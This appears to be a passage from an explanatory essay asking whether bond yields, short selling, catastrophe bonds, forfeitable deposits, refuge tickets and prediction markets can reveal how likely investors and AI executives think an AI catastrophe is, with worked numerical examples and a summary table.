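Those yields date from a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show what investors believe in 2026. They are also an imprecise measure of belief. Asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' opinions, so if people with a tenth of the wealth had believed in the 30% risk and everyone else had ignored it, the yield would have been only about 0.36 percentage points higher. The ten-year real yield rose by more than 2.6 points between March and December 2022, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation, and nobody could have picked out the effect of AI. Even if the whole market accepted the median answer in the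 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 5% risk over a century, that would add only 0.05 points. Low real rates are therefore evidence mainly against a widespread belief in a large, near-term risk.

Market prices count against extreme optimists too. Someone who thinks AI will multiply the world's wealth within ten years has to explain those prices just as much as someone who thinks it will kill us.

Interest rates also depend on which kind of doom people fear. Fear of extinction raises real rates, but fear of a disaster that leaves survivors poor can lower them, because it gives people a reason to save. Uncertainty about future income also encourages saving. If investors worried equally about extinction and about a terrible but survivable war, interest rates might be normal.

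Chow and colleagues have decent evidence that rates rise with expected growth, including data on inflation-linked bonds from several countries. For extinction risk, they had to rely on studies of how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect shorter lives, but people who expect to die early can still leave savings to their children, which would be impossible after extinction. The effect of extinction risk on saving could therefore be larger than these studies suggest, or people might find the risk too remote to act on.

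Expecting faster growth doesn't always raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if AI keeps inventing new goods that people badly want, people could keep saving so that they can buy them. Expectations of a boom would then not show up in the bond market, though expectations of extinction still would.

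A trader who thinks the market is wrong can sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. In the example above, she would make about $25 on each $85 bond if everyone else suddenly came to share her 30% estimate. If nobody does, she makes nothing and pays the costs of the trade for years. If AI then kills everyone without warning, yields never rise and she still makes nothing. Even if she is right about the danger, her profit depends on other people becoming frightened in time.

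This may explain why few traders have studied the question. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, the LessWrong copy of the argument, suggested that traders might ignore transformative AI because they can't profit from analysing it. If so, low yields don't show that investors considered the danger and judged it small.

### How yields move when AI companies release models

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so their changes when AI news arrives may be more informative than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, exciting releases should push yields up. Instead, long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average,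 and stayed lower for about six weeks.

The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. That makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. Two tests with different assumptions, both corrected for looking at many bonds at once, gave the chance of a result this extreme if the releases had no effect. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, the chance was about 4% in the first test and 8% in the second. With 30 trading days on either side, the figures were 13% and 15%.

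In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Taken literally, the second figure implies that investors thought at least one of these less likely after the average release.

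Both readings are implausible when the changes are added up over 30 releases. If the changes lasted, the releases would have lowered investors' estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.9 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or about 25% over ten years, unless other news kept raising it between releases. Under the other reading, the releases would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth rate.

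Several economists have therefore looked for other explanations. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the idea, wealth shifts to people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, expresses doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. In related work by Kung, good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

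According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. A theory of what investors believe about AI should explain both results.

If Maresca is right, expecting a boom could lower interest rates while expecting extinction could raise them, so the two effects might cancel out. Investors seem to react to AI, but nobody can yet infer a p(doom) from their reaction.

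### Shorting shares and giving up on pensions

The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged people who fear AI to act on that fear in the markets, for instance by shorting shares. The challenge sounds fair because anyone with a brokerage account can do this without finding someone to bet against.

The kind of AI that could kill everyone would probably be very profitable first. If someone who expects a catastrophe shorts $10,000 of an AI company's shares and the price triples, she has lost $20,000. The broker can demand more cash as the price rises, so she may have to close her position before the crash she correctly predicted. If the catastrophe is sudden, there won't be a crash for her to profit from.

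She might still profit from a scare along the way. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a frightening accident that halves the price of AI shares, and that otherwise they will rise by 15%. Her expected loss over a year on a $10,000 short position is 0.9 × $1,500 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $850. The chance of an accident would have to be above 23% a year for her to expect a profit. Refusing to short is therefore good evidence against the sincerity of someone who predicts that investors will panic soon, but very weak evidence against that of someone who expects AI to look like a success until the catastrophe.

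Some worried people own shares in Nvidia instead, and have made a lot of money. This shows they expected AI to become powerful, but not that they expected it to become deadly. AI share prices are no better a guide to whether investors expect a catastrophe. Chow and colleagues point out that a coming boom would raise companies' profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so share prices could rise or fall even if nobody feared extinction.

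Giving up saving seems more natural for a pessimist. Nate Soares, who puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 50%, has reportedly stopped saving for retirement. For someone who puts it at 30%, though, the benefit of spending early is surprisingly small.

Suppose a woman has $2 million to last her 40 years. Her savings earn nothing after inflation, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing. If she is sure of living that long, she should spend $50,000 a year. If she comes to believe there is a 30% chance that everyone will die in ten years' time, she should instead spend about $64,500 a year for the first ten years and about $45,200 a year after that. The change benefits her only as much as an extra 1.3% to spend every year would. If she had to borrow at a high rate to make it, or worried at all about being wrong, she might reasonably keep to her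 original plan.

At 50% she should spend $80,000 a year and then $40,000 a year, and the benefit rises to about 5.6%. So Soares has more reason to change his habits than most people who state a p(doom). A pessimist with some hope of survival also has to plan for old age.

This weakens the argument from interest rates a little. If everyone believed in a 30% risk and acted on it, rates would rise by the full 3.6 points. But if acting on the belief is worth so little to each person, many believers may keep saving out of habit, and rates would rise by less.

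### Catastrophe bonds on smaller disasters

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return unless a defined disaster happens, in which case they lose some or all of their money to the bond's sponsor. The sponsor, usually a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), pays for this protection. Reti (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, explains that existing bonds typically cover natural disasters and cyberattacks. He proposes that leading AI developers sponsor bonds covering AI catastrophes. He runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would presumably gain if the idea caught on, but that is no reason to think the idea is bad.

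Suppose a one-year bond wipes out its investors if an AI incident kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Ordinary safe bonds pay 4%, and this one pays 7%, a spread of 3 percentage points. An investor who puts in $100 gets back either $107 or nothing. If q is the probability of the incident and he cares only about his average return, he is indifferent when

(1 − q) × $107 = $104,

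which gives a q of 2.8%. But most investors want extra pay for the risk of losing everything. If they insist on averaging $105, q is only 1.9%. So a 3% spread implies a probability of at most about 3%, and the true figure depends on a risk premium that nobody can observe directly. For an unfamiliar danger like AI, that premium might be large.

The Wave 9 panel's forecasts imply about a 4% chance per year of an incident of this size up to 2035, so if the experts are right, investors should demand a spread much higher than 3%. An optimist who considers the danger imaginary should see the 3% spread as extra return for no extra risk. Jensen Huang or Yann LeCun could show some confidence by risking money on such a bond, which prepaid bets on extinction don't allow them to do. They could also refuse without contradicting themselves, because someone can expect AI accidents and still think extinction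 absurd.

Nobody could price a bond on extinction itself this way, because its investors wouldn't be alive to miss their money.

AI catastrophe bonds are still only a proposal. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes the core problem as the lack of past losses, which insurers and investors normally use to estimate risks. A reader who commented at AI Frontiers thought it would be harder to decide when a bond should pay out. For example, if the trigger is an AI controlling a certain amount of money, it is unclear whether an account would count if it were in the name of a person who does whatever the AI wants.

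Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose bonds for the risks of present-day systems and deliberately leave existential threats aside. Developers whose systems seemed more dangerous or less predictable would pay more to raise money. For the largest risks, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that developers might insure one another, with governments as a backstop. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government cover AI disasters itself and charge developers according to the risk. Participation would be mandatory, so it would not be evidence of what a developer's managers believe.

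Even accurate market prices for smaller disasters may not help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, the pseudonymous creator of several markets on AI disasters of different sizes hopes to plot a curve through their prices. The frequency of earthquakes and wars often falls by a constant factor each time their size doubles, a pattern called a power law.

Suppose prices implied a 10% chance each year of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people and a 1% chance of one that kills at least 100,000. The probability falls tenfold for each hundredfold increase in deaths. If that pattern continued up to 8 billion deaths, the chance of extinction would be about 0.0035% a year. But if the second price had implied 2%, the estimate would be about 0.039%, eleven times as high. The risk premium could easily cause a small error like this in the price of a rare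 disaster, and such an error makes the extrapolation nearly useless.

The curve also assumes that extinction is a larger version of an ordinary accident. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to win at its first serious attempt, so there might be few medium-sized disasters before extinction. Metaculus forecasters also seem not to have expected a smooth curve. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, they once gave a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would wipe out most of humanity. Smaller disasters might even make extinction less likely if they frighten governments into acting, as some of the Wave 9 panel expected.

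### Money a company would lose

An AI company or its chief executive could post a bond, depositing a large sum and agreeing to lose it if something specified went wrong, much as a tenant does with a security deposit. What we can learn from such a bond depends on whether they would lose the money for breaking a promise or for causing harm.

A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did could make that promise much more believable by depositing $10 billion. It would forfeit the money if it refused inspections that its main rivals had accepted. The deposit would not reveal anyone's p(doom), because an executive who puts the risk at 1% and means to keep the promise could agree to it as readily as one who puts it at 30%. A company that had no intention of slowing down might also agree if it was sure that its main rivals would never accept inspections, so the deposit is most convincing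 when those rivals are likely to accept.

A deposit that an executive loses if harm occurs does test a belief, but the less worried he is, the less he expects to lose by offering it. Suppose he will lose $1 billion if his company's models cause a disaster of the kind in the catastrophe bond. If he thinks the chance is 4% a year, he expects to lose $40 million a year. If he thinks it is 0.1%, he expects to lose $1 million. So an executive who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.3 and eagerly offers a deposit is, if anything, showing confidence in his own company. He may sincerely think that his rivals are the dangerous ones. Or he may want the threat of losing the money to keep his staff careful. That would be a good reason to offer the deposit, but the offer would again be little evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

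Someone would also have to decide whether a breach had happened and who got the money. Rivals would search hard for breaches if they stood to collect, but they might also invent some. An article in Lawfare proposes a related scheme that would make companies watch one another without any deposits. If one company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to the risk it posed. Every company would then have a financial reason to care about the least careful one. But since the law would compel companies to pay, their beliefs would show only in how hard they lobbied for or against the scheme.

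### Refuge tickets

In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes shelter tickets as something people could buy today that would stay valuable until very near a catastrophe. Each ticket would entitle its owner to a place in a well-stocked refuge on a particular future date, and people could trade tickets years in advance. If a disaster began, the staff would seal the doors with the ticket holders inside.

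The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people are. To remove these effects, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* suggests building a plain hotel beside each refuge, with similar living conditions but no protection. The number of hotel tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket would then measure the danger. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at under $14,000 per person per year.

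The ratio still doesn't yield a probability by itself. Suppose one refuge ticket trades for two hotel tickets. That price fits a 1% chance of disaster on that date if buyers think a refuge place would then be worth about 100 times as much as a hotel room. It fits a 0.1% chance equally well if they think the place would be worth about 1,000 times as much. Changes in the ratio are more useful. Hanson proposes selling some tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. If refuge tickets were cheaper relative to hotel tickets with the policy than without it, traders would seem to think the policy made the world safer.

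The scheme suits pandemics and nuclear war better than it suits AI. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including people in bunkers, so he has no reason to pay extra for a refuge. If everyone agreed with him, a refuge ticket would cost the same as a hotel ticket, just as it would if everyone thought AI was harmless.

A commenter on Hanson's first post expected that in a real crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replies, in effect, that prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the staff will honour the tickets. He also accepts that ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so someone would have to subsidise the refuges for the information and the extra chance of survival. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises the deeper concern that people are irrational about existential risks and markets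 can do little to correct them.

### Markets on extinction itself

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents normally suggests a probability of about 30%. This doesn't work for a contract on human extinction, because no buyer would be alive to collect. Its price should be close to zero whether the risk is 0.01% or 90%. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that this is a large part of why the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi don't offer such contracts.

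The essay shows that a weaker form of the problem affects contracts on other events. A trader should price a contract at the probability of the event *given that humanity survives*, because winnings and losses matter to her only if she is alive. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2036, and that in half of those cases it kills everyone. Out of 100 futures, humanity survives in 90, and the contract pays in 10 of those. She should pay about 11 cents per dollar of payout, not 20. Someone who read the price as the probability of the event would underestimate the danger by almost half.

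For less deadly events, the distortion is usually tiny. In the essay's rough example, made in 2025, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would delay advanced AI and so reduce the risk of doom that year from 3% to 0.2%. That lower risk would raise the right price of a contract on the invasion from 9 cents to 9.27 cents. The distortion disappears if the contract pays out well before any catastrophe, since the winners have time to spend the money.

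Manifold, a site where people trade with play money called mana, has markets on AI doom. A reader commenting on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called these markets "mana-weighted polls", because traders who bet on doom can't benefit from being right. They are best treated as surveys in which some people's answers count more than others'.

### What each could reveal about someone who says 0.3

| Instrument | Does it exist? | Who pays, and when | What the price implies | What it could reveal about someone who says 0.3 |
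|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term inflation-linked bonds | Yes | Lenders pay now; the government repays later | A blend of investors' views on growth, danger and much else | Whether many investors share his view, not whether he believes it |
| Shorting AI shares | Yes | The short seller pays if prices rise | What investors expect AI companies to earn | Whether he expects a scare before any catastrophe |
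| Catastrophe bond on a smaller AI disaster | For storms and cyberattacks; only proposed for AI | The sponsor pays a spread; investors lose their money if the disaster happens | An upper limit on the probability of that disaster | His view of smaller disasters, if he buys or sponsors one |
| Deposit lost for breaking a promise | A hypothetical for AI companies | The company pays now and gets the money back if it keeps its word | Nothing about doom | Commitment to the promise, whatever his credence |
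| Deposit lost for causing harm | A hypothetical for AI companies | The company pays now and loses the money if its models do defined harm | Nothing directly, as there is no market | Confidence in his own company |
| Refuge tickets | Only proposed | Buyers pay years ahead | Changes in the risk of disasters that a refuge could survive | Whether he expects a disaster that some people could survive |
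| Prediction market on extinction | With play money | Traders stake mana now | Almost nothing with real money; an opinion poll with mana | Very little, because a bet costs him nothing he can spend |
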